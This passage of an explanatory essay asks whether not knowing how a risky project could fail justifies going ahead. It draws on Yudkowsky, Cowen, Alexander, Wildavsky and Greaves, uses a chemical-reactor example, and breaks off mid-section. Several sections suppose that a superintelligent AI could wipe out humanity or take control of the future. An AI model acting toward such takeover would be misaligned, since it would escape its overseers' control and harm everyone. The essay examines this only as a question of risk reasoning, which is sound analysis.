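# "You do not know it cannot work": whether ignorance of how a risky project could fail is a reason to go ahead

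## The argument and what it claims

"You do not know it cannot work" is a reply that people who want to start a risky technical project sometimes give their critics. The critic warns that the machine, the drug or the dam may fail and do great harm. The builder answers that nobody has shown it will, and takes this as a reason to begin, or at least as permission. The exchange is most common over things no one has built before, because neither side has much evidence from past cases. Much of the modern argument developed around artificial intelligence, but it raises a general question about what people may conclude from not knowing how a plan could go wrong, and what they may then do.

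People have drawn very different conclusions from not knowing how a risky project could fail. Some hold that this ignorance leaves the builder free to go ahead. Others hold that it is no reason for or against the project, that it counts against the project, or that anyone who claims something is safe must provide evidence, whatever critics can or cannot show.

### Where the sentence comes from

The wording goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI and a founder of the Singularity Institute, a research group later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His blog post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), dated 30 September 2008, describes his dealings with people who wanted to build artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a human's. He thought their proposals, where coherent enough to count as such, would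 end in disaster. They answered, as he tells it, "I do not know it cannot work". When he tried to explain how few designs would turn out well, they asked, "How can you be so sure I won't win the lottery?"

In the original, the builder appeals to his own ignorance, whereas "you do not know" turns the same thought into a challenge to the critic. Yudkowsky names none of these people and gives no transcript, so the phrase is probably his summary of many conversations rather than a record of one.

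Most of the post is about the time when he was on the builders' side himself. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, another essay in which he looks back on his early views, reconstructs the case he made in 1997 for creating a superintelligence, a mind far beyond human ability, as fast as possible. He started by admitting that he did not know whether life has any meaning. But if it has none, he reasoned, then every outcome is worth zero, and that possibility adds nothing to any calculation of expected utility (the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability, all added up). He concluded that one may act as if life has a meaning. Humans were still arguing about what the meaning is, so the problem was probably too hard for them, and a superintelligence should solve it. He answered the objection that such a machine might wipe out humanity by arguing that anyone who raised it was claiming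 either that wiping out humanity was the right thing to do, or that nothing is right, in which case they had no ground for objecting.

This strange argument has a familiar form, in which an admission of ignorance becomes permission to proceed at full speed. Yudkowsky later concluded that, having "proved" that the awkward possibility did not matter, he saw no need to define "intelligence" or "meaning" rigorously. He was also in a hurry because he feared that weapons built with nanotechnology, machinery on the scale of molecules, would arrive before superintelligence.

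The plan rested on a belief that a sufficiently intelligent mind would also be a good one. In an email exchange from December 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) argued that if something really is the moral thing to do, one could rely on superintelligences to follow the same reasoning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom answered that he was "not at all certain" of this, and pointed out that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked. Bostrom had a doubt and an analogy but no demonstration that the plan would fail, so Yudkowsky could truthfully have told him that he did not know it could not work.

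By 2001 Yudkowsky had partly changed his position. He now urged builders to aim for "Friendly" AI, his term in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* for benevolent AI. He recalls in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he urged this only "just to be sure". He thought that if you could not tell whether one design would be friendly, you should pick another that you knew would be. He did not think he knew whether a superintelligence could turn everything within reach into paperclips.

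By his account, he changed his mind while trying to write a science-fiction story. The plot needed a mindless device that forced certain outcomes. Comparing this device with human intelligence and natural selection led him to the general idea of an optimization process, which narrows the future to a small range of possible outcomes. Such a process steers towards whatever goal its makers have given it, good or bad. He then looked back at his 1997 design and concluded that it would have converted everything it could reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run, and wiped out the human species for no purpose.

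The 2008 post dates this moment to late 2002. Yudkowsky warns in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he is unsure of the order of events and even the years, and a commenter there remembered most of it happening about a year earlier. The change of mind itself is more certain, because in a mailing-list message of 29 December 2004 Yudkowsky already described his old faith in the benevolence of superintelligences as a mistake.

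Yudkowsky drew a rule from this: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." The ground might hide a landmine, however clever the reasons for stepping on it. The story is useful as an account of how an able person can talk himself into ignoring a gap in his own knowledge. It is much weaker as evidence about what the 1997 design would have done, because nobody built it and the verdict rests on the theory he held afterwards. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical essay from 2022, offers evidence that he made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. His certainty in 2008 about the unbuilt design may be another example.

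### The argument, step by step

Suppose a company wants to run a new kind of chemical reactor at full scale beside a town. If the design is sound, the total benefit to everyone is 100 units. If it has a fatal fault, meaning one that will cause a disaster at full scale, the loss is 900 units. Suppose also that the initial probability of a fatal fault is 50%. This figure is only an illustration and isn't based on data from real reactors.

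An engineer from outside the company tells the board that in a vessel this large the reaction could run away, heating itself faster than the cooling can cope with. She thinks this likely but cannot prove it. The chairman says that she does not know it cannot work, and the board votes to build. His reasoning, written out, is something like this:

1. If the reactor works, it will bring a large gain.
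2. Nobody has shown that the reactor will fail.
3. So the reactor may work.
4. When a project may work and would bring a large gain, it is reasonable to go ahead.
5. So it is reasonable to go ahead with the reactor.

I­f there is a mistake here, it is in the word "may". In line 3 it means only that nothing anybody knows excludes success. For line 4 to be believable, it has to mean that success is likely enough, given what failure would cost. Those are a long way apart. "Nobody has shown that it will fail" can be true of a reactor with a 1% chance of a fatal fault, and just as true of one with a 99% chance. Lottery tickets make the point quickly: before an honest draw nobody can show that a particular ticket will lose, and a man who gives up his job on the strength of having bought one has still made a mistake. (Yudkowsky's own answer to the lottery question was that working designs are a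 tiny target among all the possible ones. If he is right, that is information about the odds, which the chairman has not supplied.)

Vladimir Nesov, commenting under Yudkowsky's post, considered the same gap from the builder's point of view. He would use a plan with as little as a 1% chance of success if doom was otherwise almost certain, but only if one *knew* it had that chance. He later added that he did not mean "maybe it'll work, dunno", which is compatible with any probability of success. To know that a plan has a 1% chance, somebody must understand the problem well enough to explain where the 1% comes from.

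The chairman's reply also requires the engineer to meet a standard that almost no critic could meet. Knowing that a thing *cannot* work generally takes something like a law of nature against it, as physicists have against perpetual-motion machines, and few serious proposals break a law of nature. She will therefore nearly always have to admit that she does not know. The discussion will then have moved from her claim that a runaway is likely to a far stronger claim she never made, that the project cannot work. She could equally tell him that he does not know it *can* work.

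The chairman may still be right to build. Perhaps most reactors of this general type have worked, or the operators could catch a runaway in time, or the town badly needs what the plant would make. Any of these would help to show that the plant is likely enough to succeed, which does not follow from the fact that no one has shown it will fail. But the chairman would have to give the reason, and the engineer could then dispute it.

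### What "no known fault" can mean

In engineering, a *failure mode* is a specific way a system can fail. One failure mode of the reactor is that the cooling pump stops, the mixture overheats and the vessel bursts. An *unknown unknown* is something that affects the outcome and that nobody on the project has thought of. Nobody can give a current example from their own project, because unknown unknowns come to light afterwards.

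When the chairman tells the town that the reactor has no known fault, his listeners cannot tell how hard anyone has looked for one. Perhaps nobody has. On the day the designers finish their drawings, the reactor has no known faults because nobody has checked them yet. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* compares this condition to a blank spot on a map that may conceal a landmine and to a black box that nobody has opened. If nobody has looked for faults, the town learns nothing about the reactor from hearing that none are known.

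People may also have looked for a fault and found none. Suppose the company ran a small version of the reactor for six months without trouble. That is evidence, but its strength depends on whether the trial could have exposed the fault. A small vessel has more wall per litre than a large one, so it sheds heat more easily. A runaway reaction that would destroy the full-size reactor might never occur in the small one, however long the team ran it. The trial therefore gives the town little evidence about that fault.

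The chairman's strongest possible claim is that someone has ruled the fault out. A chemist might calculate that even if the cooling failed and the whole charge reacted at once, the mixture could not get hot enough to burst the vessel. If the chemist is right about what is in the mixture, this answers the engineer about a burst vessel, but it has no bearing on other failures, such as a leak of poisonous gas.

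Several people have raised this limit as an objection to Yudkowsky's demand for positive knowledge. Commenting on the 2008 post, Lara Foster asked how he would ever be sure that there was no landmine, who would check his work, and how he could be certain that the hardware would work as intended. Alex U, another commenter, objected that a standard of complete proof would justify delaying almost any technology, including the water wheel. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a critique of the Singularity Institute's research programme, adds that a proof of safety may simply be wrong, so one should treat it as uncertain, like any other belief. These objections seem correct. Outside pure mathematics, and to some extent inside it, "ruled out" has to mean something like "made very improbable by an argument that other people can check". Meeting that standard still takes far more than not knowing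 how a project could fail, and a builder who has such an argument would do better to present it than to say that nobody can prove him wrong.

### Three questions that the reply runs together

The engineer and the chairman may have as many as three disagreements, though they appear to have only one. They may disagree about how likely the reactor is to work, whether the company should go ahead, and who must show what beforehand. Agreeing on one of these questions would not settle the others.

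To estimate the likelihood, people usually start from a *prior*, the probability they give to a claim before they count the evidence in question, such as the 50% in the reactor story. One common way to arrive at a prior is to look for a *base rate*, which is how often similar things have turned out a given way in the past. If three of the last forty new types of reactor had failed disastrously, the base rate would be three in forty, and the next question would be whether those forty were really similar. Yudkowsky's landmine example is vivid partly because it skips this step. The reader pictures a field with a mine in it, but that picture can't show how often such fields contain mines.

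Whether to go ahead depends not only on the odds but also on what there is to gain and lose, and on what happens if one holds back. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, wrote under Yudkowsky's post that if somebody was going to switch on a superintelligent machine, he would rather it were one that would *probably* kill everyone than one that almost certainly would because its makers had never considered safety. Legg was not appealing to ignorance. He was prepared to work with terrible odds because he expected somebody else to get there first with worse ones. Conversely, a townsman might believe that the reactor is very probably sound and still vote against it because of what would happen to the town if he was wrong.

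The *burden of proof* is the rule that determines which side must bring evidence, and so which side loses if nobody does. In a criminal trial the burden is on the prosecution, so the accused goes free if the prosecution brings no evidence. If objectors must prove harm, the chairman can win by saying "you do not know it cannot work", because the engineer has no proof. But if builders must show safety, the chairman loses, because he has offered no evidence that the project is safe.

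Yudkowsky seems to have lived by both rules. In *Raised in Technophilia* he recalls his father saying that if the present system had existed a hundred years earlier, it would have outlawed the automobile to protect the saddle industry. A boy who took that to heart would expect the people who want to stop a new machine to prove their case. Yudkowsky reports resolving in late 2002 to stay put until he knew that the ground was safe, which puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to step forward. Someone who thought the ground was probably clear of mines could still adopt this rule, because it doesn't include an estimate of how many there are.

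## The case for going ahead without knowing

A person who follows Yudkowsky's rule of staying put until you know the ground is safe may never cross the field. People who reject the rule often have better reasons than the chairman's. They argue that nobody has ever known in advance where a major technology would lead, and that anyone who had waited to find out would still be waiting. They don't claim that a project is safe because nobody has shown it to be dangerous.

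### Fire, printing and "radical agnosticism"

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, made the best-known recent case of this kind in March 2023. It appeared on Marginal Revolution, a blog he co-writes, as *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier, and Yudkowsky and others were warning that more powerful AI might kill everyone. Cowen thought it was a mistake to argue on their terms, so he did not try to rebut their arguments one by one.

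Cowen's evidence is historical. Nobody at the beginning of printing or the fossil fuel era had much idea of the changes it would bring. Printing helped make the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also brought the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and perhaps contributed to the Wars of Religion. Cowen would still take the printing press "in a heartbeat". He imagines somebody objecting to fire because everything will burn. The danger was real, but it would have been a terrible reason to go without fire. He concludes that nobody can foresee the longer-term results of AI, including Yudkowsky and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

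The essay's more original argument is that people who try to foresee the future anyway will find destruction easier to describe than success, just as it is easier to destroy than to create. Somebody in 1450 could have told a short, convincing story about how printed pamphlets would lead Christians to kill one another. To explain how Europe would survive this and grow richer, he would have needed to foresee newspapers, patent law, vaccination and much else. Cowen appeals to Friedrich Hayek, the economist who stressed how much a society depends on knowledge scattered among millions of people, none of whom could set it all out. Cowen thinks that the longer someone reasons about the future from scratch, the gloomier he will become and the more he will suffer from an "illusion of predictability".

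This is a serious point in terms of probability. Suppose the prior probability that some new technology is disastrous is 10%. Suppose too that, of the clever people who spend a year arguing about it, 80% become convinced of disaster if the technology is dangerous and 70% do if it is harmless, because the gloomy story is easier to tell in either case. Then hearing that one of them is convinced should raise the probability only from 10% to about 11%. These figures are made up, but they show that Cowen's point depends on long argument making people pessimistic about almost anything. They also show a limit to the point, since a person who ignores the arguments is still left with the prior of 10%.

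Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is pretty unlikely and that death by AI is a "distant possibility" like all the rest. He still favoured work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their makers intend, and had funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

He also raises the obvious objection by asking whether you would step into a plane if you had radical uncertainty about whether it could land. He answers that people will face radical uncertainty whatever anyone decides about AI. Most living Americans have known only American dominance and fairly slow technological change, and he expects that period to end regardless, so he thinks people may as well gain something from the change. If America waits, it may face a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, and he saw no real prospect of an international agreement.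 He therefore concludes that "we should take the plunge."

Like Shane Legg's remark about preferring the less reckless builder, this last step depends on what will happen if one holds back, not on ignorance. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, drew the opposite conclusion from much the same uncertainty. The Free Press, an American online publication, reprinted Cowen's essay the week Hinton left Google, and its editor quoted Hinton's view that companies should not scale up the technology further until they understood whether they could control it.

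### Safety as something people discover

Cowen's essay does not explain how people came to live fairly safely with fire. Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, had already offered a general answer in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that people seldom know in advance what is safe and discover it mostly by trying things, getting some of them wrong and correcting the mistakes. He opposed "trial without error", a rule under which nobody may try anything new without first proving that it will do no harm. Much of that proof has to come from experience with the thing itself, so forbidding the trial also prevents people from collecting the evidence needed to meet the rule.

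Wildavsky used the example of a jogger, who is more likely to have a heart attack while running than while sitting down, but whose regular exercise lowers his overall risk. Someone who considered only the dangers of the run would tell him to stay in his chair, which would make him less safe. New technology likewise tends to bring new dangers while removing old ones. Wildavsky accepted prevention where people understand a danger and can see it coming. For everything else, he put more trust in resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover from it. He thought societies become more resilient by growing richer and learning more, which they do partly by taking risks.

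This gives the chairman of the reactor company a positive reason to run a reactor, because engineers will learn from it how to run the next one more safely. But it isn't a reason to run the first one at full scale beside a town when he could build it in a desert. Wildavsky defended trial and error as a way of taking on small dangers to avoid large ones. That requires failures that people survive, notice and can correct, so his defence is much weaker for a trial that nobody could repeat.

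The American political writer Richard Hanania makes a related case about AI in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?* (2026), where he calls safety "a process, not an endpoint". He compares the more alarming AI security incidents to crash tests of cars with the seatbelts and airbags removed. Outside medicine, he says, important technologies practically always come with risks, and people usually discover them quickly, as they did with cars, railways and aeroplanes.

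If that is right, people can usually learn by trial and error, but there are exceptions. Chlorofluorocarbons came into use around 1930 as refrigerants much safer than the poisonous gases they replaced. The people using them had no error to learn from for more than forty years, until chemists warned in 1974 that the chemicals could destroy the ozone layer.

### When experts said it could not work

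Builders also point out that experts have been wrong when they were very sure something was impossible. The best-known cases are real, though people often quote them carelessly.

In December 1896 the physicist Lord Kelvin declined to join the Aeronautical Society, writing that he had not "the smallest molecule of faith" in aerial navigation other than ballooning. The blunter line usually attributed to him, that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible, has no clear source. In October 1903, less than two months before the Wright brothers flew, Simon Newcomb, a leading American astronomer, suggested that flight might be among the problems man can never solve.

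On 13 January 1920 the *New York Times* mocked the rocket pioneer Robert Goddard in an editorial. The writer thought a rocket could not work in a vacuum because it would have nothing to push against, and that Goddard seemed to lack the knowledge of physics "ladled out daily in high schools". A rocket pushes against its own exhaust, so it can work in a vacuum. The newspaper published a correction on 17 July 1969, the day after Apollo 11 took off for the Moon.

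Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester in September 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* and soon afterwards had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's team produced one in Chicago in December 1942.

The editorial writer and Rutherford made different kinds of mistakes. The editorial writer had his physics wrong, and any competent physicist could have corrected him immediately. Rutherford seems to have been right that the method he was describing, firing particles at atoms, was a very inefficient way to get energy. But he wrongly extended that judgment to all methods, including one that nobody had thought of yet. His mistake supports the builder's case because it shows how a critic can know a great deal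 about a problem and still miss the solution.

But these stories are a biased sample of expert judgments, because people remember a verdict of impossibility when somebody refutes it in public. In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual-motion machines. No inventor has proved it wrong since, but nobody cites that decision to encourage investors. To find out how often such verdicts are wrong, one would have to collect them before anyone knew the outcomes and then count the errors. A few famous mistakes can't show whether experts are wrong half the time or one time in a thousand.

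Rutherford's case also raises a problem for the builder, because experts who can be wrong that a machine will not work can also be wrong that a disaster will not happen. Less than twelve years after his speech, atomic bombs destroyed two cities. Anyone who had warned of such bombs in 1933 would presumably have had the warning dismissed as moonshine too.

### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, answered Cowen within days in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain and nobody can predict anything about it, it will be fine. Alexander had seen people reason the same way about the arrival of AI. They had no idea when it would come and concluded that it was far away, but he observed that things with unknown timing sometimes happen soon.

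He said that he had trouble working out what the strong version of Cowen's argument was, and he tried three possibilities.

Perhaps Cowen meant that the base rate for things killing humanity is very low, and that with so much uncertainty nobody can produce an argument strong enough to justify a higher estimate. Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what was about to happen, and it would be strange to conclude from that that there was nothing to worry about. There is no base rate for alien starships or for the creation of minds more capable than human ones.

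One can estimate the risk from similar cases. There have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none has killed humanity, which suggests a rate of about 0%. Alexander responds with a different comparison. He says that a more intelligent species has followed an earlier one in the human family about a dozen times, as *Homo erectus* followed *Homo habilis*, and wiped it out each time. That suggests a rate of about 100%. Members of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, call this kind of argument "reference class tennis", because each side answers the other's comparison with one that suits it better. They say it is best not to argue this way at all.

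Alexander's series of species is open to dispute, because nobody designed *Homo erectus* and a species that slowly turns into another has not really lost to it. The series of inventions is also flawed, since no historian could have survived to record an invention that killed everybody. Even a 10% weight on the species, with the other 90% on the inventions, gives a risk of about 10%, which few people would call very low. Refusing to compare at all seems too strict, because some comparisons are better than others. Alexander's narrower complaint is that choosing between them requires arguments and that Cowen had offered none.

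Alexander suggests that "all the possibilities are distant" could also mean that if there are a hundred ways things could go and dying is one of them, the chance of dying is 1%. In the starship example, the aliens may be scientists who have come to study us, or missionaries, or long dead. They may want to buy uranium and leave, or to colonise Venus. Killing all humans is one possibility among several dozen more. Adding harmless endings to the list could bring the estimated risk below half a percent without anyone learning anything about the ship. Alexander objects that nobody has shown the items on the list to be equally likely or equally specific, which is a general problem with counting outcomes. Cowen is right that any one detailed story about how AI might kill everyone is improbable, but the critics claim that *some* such story will come true, which is more probable than any one of them,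 perhaps much more.

Cowen probably did not think that a danger nobody can prove has a probability of zero, since he called the risk distant and did not deny that it existed. That view would rest on an *argument from ignorance*, which infers that a claim is false because nobody has shown it to be true. Alexander's example is the early response to the new coronavirus in Wuhan. Doctors looked for studies of whether it could spread between people, found none, and announced that there was no evidence it could. They did not think they needed evidence that it couldn't. Alexander says that without proof either way, one has to make a best guess, usually from base rates. It is sensible to doubt that an untested drug cures cancer, because most things don't, but there is no comparable reason to think the starship is harmless.

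Alexander's best question is what Cowen means by "distant". Alexander put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 33%, though Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, finds that he has given figures between one in five and one in three. Cowen could mean 33% too, or the 5–10% that Alexander takes from a survey of AI researchers, or 1%. Alexander holds that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance of being true. Anyone who gives a much lower figure must therefore be relying on something besides uncertainty, and should say what it is.

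The demand applies equally to Alexander's 33%. In the Astral Codex Ten post, he says he has thought about the question a lot but does not show where the number comes from. He does give a starting point in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (autumn 2026), where he argues that each generation of AI models is more intelligent than the last, so at some point they will exceed human intelligence. This is far simpler than the "nine-part argument" Cowen had made fun of, but getting from there to extinction still takes further steps.

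### Other replies, and a wager

Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger, agreed with Cowen about nearly every past technology but thought AI more intelligent than people would be different. He expected it to take control of the future unless many things went right, and said this expectation did not depend on any detailed scenario. He answered the question about the plane by saying that if everybody must fly some day, he would work on aircraft safety first.

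Leopold Aschenbrenner shared Cowen's optimism about technology and worry about China. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% over twenty years. He wanted a crash programme of research on controlling AI, modelled on the American effort to develop Covid vaccines, and independent tests of powerful models before companies release them.

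Aschenbrenner also had a personal objection to Cowen's agnosticism. A year earlier, when Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who had written at length about AI, was arguing that artificial general intelligence might come soon, Cowen replied that such forecasts made his head hurt. Progress was then faster than Cowen expected. Aschenbrenner pointed out that the people who had predicted it were often the ones building the systems, and that many of them were worried. Several of those who built GPT-3, an early large language model, had left OpenAI to found Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was doing too little about safety. The correct predictions are good evidence that some people could foresee something Cowen had thought unforeseeable. They are weaker evidence for those people's fears, because someone who can predict how fast machines will improve may not be able to predict what will then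 happen to humanity.

Cowen has since asked people worried about AI for a different kind of evidence. The writer Tom Chivers had said that he expected AI to boost the economy enormously, with some risk that it would kill everyone, so betting on a fall in share prices would be either terrible or pointless. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen answered that such a person could keep his shares and spend 5,000 or 10,000 a year on put options that pay out only if prices fall a long way. He thought that many or most of the bad scenarios include a period of great alarm when one could cash in before everybody dies. Few of the people worried about AI were buying such options. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, responded that the investment advice he had received from people concerned about AI safety was mostly optimistic, and that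 some of it, such as buying shares in the chip maker Nvidia, had paid off well.

Cowen's challenge tests whether people act on what they say they believe. It provides little evidence about how likely disaster is, because people can be bad at hedging against a real danger. The challenge is also hard to reconcile with radical agnosticism, because to make it he has to claim some knowledge of how the bad scenarios would unfold.

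### A policy for a whole society

According to Aschenbrenner, Cowen complained that Alexander and Mowshowitz had not applied historical analysis or addressed his argument about China. Cowen has a point about Alexander, whose post does not discuss China and who answers Cowen's claim about American society with a joke that its real talent is for strangling innovation.

The claim needs a better answer because it supports the best defence of Cowen. Near the end of the Marginal Revolution essay, he writes that "we designed/tolerated our decentralized society so we could take the plunge." One can read this as a claim about policy, that societies that let people try things without first proving them safe have, on the whole, done better than societies that did not. They did better even though they could not tell in advance which inventions would turn out well.

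Suppose that 95 of 100 new projects will each gain 10 units and the other five will each lose 40, but nobody can tell which are which. A government that allows them all gains 950 units and loses 200, for a net gain of 750, while one that forbids them all gains nothing. The minister in charge doesn't know how any given project will turn out, but he doesn't commit the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, because he never concludes that a particular project will be fine. This is the stronger argument, though Cowen's essay fits this reading only in part, since "distant possibility" sounds like a claim about probability.

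The minister has to assume that no single loss is large enough to outweigh the gains. If one of the five bad projects would lose 10,000 units instead of 40, allowing every project would leave society more than 9,000 units worse off. He also has to assume that the next project is like the earlier ones. Presenting the argument for going ahead as a policy does not settle whether AI is another printing press or something closer to a new species, which Cowen and Alexander were already arguing about.

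Finally, he assumes that nobody can pick out the bad projects beforehand. If an engineer can recognise even one of them, the best policy is to stop that one and allow the others. Free societies often do something like this when they test new drugs before doctors may prescribe them and certify airliners before passengers board. So a good general record for letting people try is not enough reason to dismiss an engineer who has specific evidence about a specific reactor. To set her warning aside, Cowen needs his claim that nobody can foresee such things, or that long argument breeds false alarm, so the policy version still depends on a view about what people can know.

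Much of what Cowen wrote on the subject in 2026 is about the downsides of holding back. *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (Cowen, 2026), a column for The Free Press, appeared under a summary saying that the government may be tempted to put brakes on AI but that America's enemies won't. Cowen still favors some precaution. In the column's closing passage, which he reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), he recommends "tech accelerationism mixed with capitalism" along with a distrust of the American state, because he thinks the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself".

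That summer, when a friend asked what could stop or significantly slow the advance of AI, he answered in The Free Press, "Not much." That is a fairly confident forecast for someone who doubts that anyone can predict the course of radical technologies, although he had allowed in 2023 that people can predict the short term imperfectly. If he is right, an outright halt is not an option, and the choice is between different ways of going ahead. Aschenbrenner had accepted this in 2023 but still wanted companies to hold back any model that failed its safety checks.

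## The case that ignorance points neither way

Cowen would go ahead although nobody can foresee the result. A more modest view is that things nobody can foresee should not affect the decision. If the engineer tells the board that the reactor may have faults nobody has thought of, a director can answer that it may also have benefits nobody has thought of. A waste product might prove more valuable than the chemical the company meant to make. The director argues that since nobody knows anything about these surprises, good ones are as likely as bad ones and they cancel on average, so the board should decide only on what it knows.

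This view supports the chairman less than he might hope. Suppose the board puts the chance of a fatal fault at 20%, based on everything it knows, including the engineer's warning about a runaway reaction. With 100 units to gain and 900 to lose, the expected value of building is 80 minus 180, a loss of 100, so the board should vote no. At 5%, the expected value is a gain of 50, and the board should vote yes even if the engineer warns of faults that nobody has imagined. The break-even point is 10%. If the unknowns cancel, they give the board no reason to change its vote in either case. But they cancel only if the good and bad surprises match in both size and likelihood, and the director has given no reason to think they do.

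### Counting the ways it could go

The director is relying on the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities one has no reason to tell apart get equal probability. The economist John Maynard Keynes gave it that name in 1921, although he did not support it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*. The principle works well in simple cases. If a prize is behind one of three doors and you know nothing else, a one in three chance for each door is hard to dispute.

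If every possible outcome is given an equal chance, the reactor's risk of exploding depends on how the outcomes are listed. If the outcomes are that it works and that it explodes, the chance of an explosion is 50%. If they are that it works, works poorly, shuts itself down or explodes, the chance is 25%. The chairman could divide the harmless outcomes into nineteen and lower the chance to 5%, well below the break-even point. The engineer could list explosions from nine different causes, such as a blocked valve, a cracked weld or a contaminated ingredient, add "works" as the tenth outcome, and arrive at 90%. Neither would have learned anything about the reactor. The philosopher Terrence Fine argued in 1973 that people who are truly ignorant about a set of alternatives are also ignorant about how to combine or subdivide them.

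Alexander saw this problem when he objected to counting harmless endings for the alien starship. But his own 50% rule for statements one knows nothing about has the same problem. It would assign 50% each to the statements that the reactor's first year will end with an explosion, with a shutdown, and with normal running. These add up to 150%, though at most one can be true. Alexander could reply that anyone who notices this already knows something about the statements. That seems right, but then the answer comes from knowing how the possibilities are related, which pure ignorance doesn't supply.

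### The cube factory

Writing the lists more carefully may not solve the problem. In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen gives the standard example, which takes its general idea from the nineteenth-century mathematician Joseph Bertrand. A factory makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. What is the probability that a given cube has an edge of 1 cm or less?

If every edge length up to 2 cm is equally likely, the probability that a cube's edge is at most 1 cm is 1/2. But we could also describe the cubes by the area of a face, which goes up to 4 square centimetres. A cube with a 1 cm edge has a face of 1 square centimetre, so if every area is equally likely, the probability is 1/4. If every volume up to 8 cubic centimetres is equally likely, it is 1/8. The same event now has three probabilities. Each description is natural and covers every possible cube, so the conflict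 doesn't come from a careless list of possibilities.

The cube problem also arises for the reactor. Suppose the board knows only that the emergency cooling will take between one and ten minutes, and that the vessel survives if it takes five minutes or less. If every time is equally likely, the chance of survival is about 44%. But an engineer might instead consider the rate of cooling, the share of the job done per minute, which lies between a tenth and the whole. If every rate is equally likely, the chance is about 89%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the same difficulty in climate science, where modellers can describe ice in clouds by how long it stays up or by how fast it falls.

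The principle has had successes, and van Fraassen recounts one from the eighteenth century. The Comte de Buffon considered a needle dropped on a floor ruled with parallel lines. If the lines are two needle-lengths apart, and every position and angle is equally likely, the needle should cross a line with probability 1/π, or about 32%. Experiments have come very close to that figure. Physics also has cases that go against the principle. If a coin toss assigned each of two particles to one of two boxes, they would share a box half the time. Photons behave as if there were only three equally likely arrangements (both in the left box, both in the right, one in each), so they share a box two thirds of the time, while electrons in the corresponding situation never do. Physicists couldn't have found out which count was correct by reflecting on their ignorance.

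Defenders of the principle answer that equal probabilities are the right way to handle ignorance, since assigning unequal ones would mean claiming knowledge one doesn't have. That is a good argument about the three doors, where whoever built them fixed the list of possibilities, but nobody has fixed such a list for an untried reactor.

### Helping an old lady across the road

Philosophers have long argued about whether unknown effects cancel out, under the name of *cluelessness*. In 2000 James Lenman argued that consequentialism, the theory that an act's consequences make it right or wrong, fails because nobody can predict the long-term consequences of anything. Hilary Greaves's partial reply to him, in *Cluelessness* (2016), is the best defence of the idea that unknown effects cancel out.

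Greaves imagines that you stop on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This slightly delays both of you, and then everybody whose path you cross. Some of these people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds is very likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is then born, who does different things and has different descendants. These effects don't die away over time, and they will probably be far larger than the good of helping her across the road.

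The good and bad effects of an act do not actually cancel out, either. If you toss a coin repeatedly, moving one step forward for heads and one back for tails, you will be on average about 8 steps from where you started after 100 tosses and about 80 after 10,000. Good and bad effects likewise partly offset each other, but the difference between them tends to grow as they accumulate. Greaves concludes that nobody can ever be much more than 50% confident that one act will turn out better than another.

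The unforeseeable consequences do cancel in *expected* value. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but so might failing to help her. Since nothing favours either possibility, they deserve equal probability, and the possible dictator drops out of the calculation. The benefit to the old lady remains, so you should help her.

Lenman had objected that this reasoning needs the principle of indifference, which he rejected. Greaves agrees that the unrestricted principle is false, but she thinks some restricted version must be true and clearly covers the case of the old lady, even if nobody can yet say exactly how it is restricted. Mason (2004) concedes more in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, holding that we need the principle in practical reasoning even though we can't defend it independently.

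Greaves calls the old lady's case simple cluelessness. She contrasts it with complex cluelessness, where there are reasons to think that an act's unforeseen effects will tend to be better than those of the alternative, other reasons to think they will tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Her main example is giving money for mosquito nets. Charity evaluators count the children saved from malaria. But saving children also changes the size of the population, which may do more good or harm than the lives saved, and there are serious arguments both ways. Outside money for health care might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide it. These possible effects don't all come in matching pairs that cancel out. The arguments that the world has too many people rest on different grounds from the arguments that it has too few, and they aren't equally strong just because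 neither side is conclusive.

### What has no mirror image

A new reactor involves some simple cluelessness. The lorries that bring the steel will delay people, and so different children will be born. The board should leave those effects out of its calculation, as in the case of the old lady.

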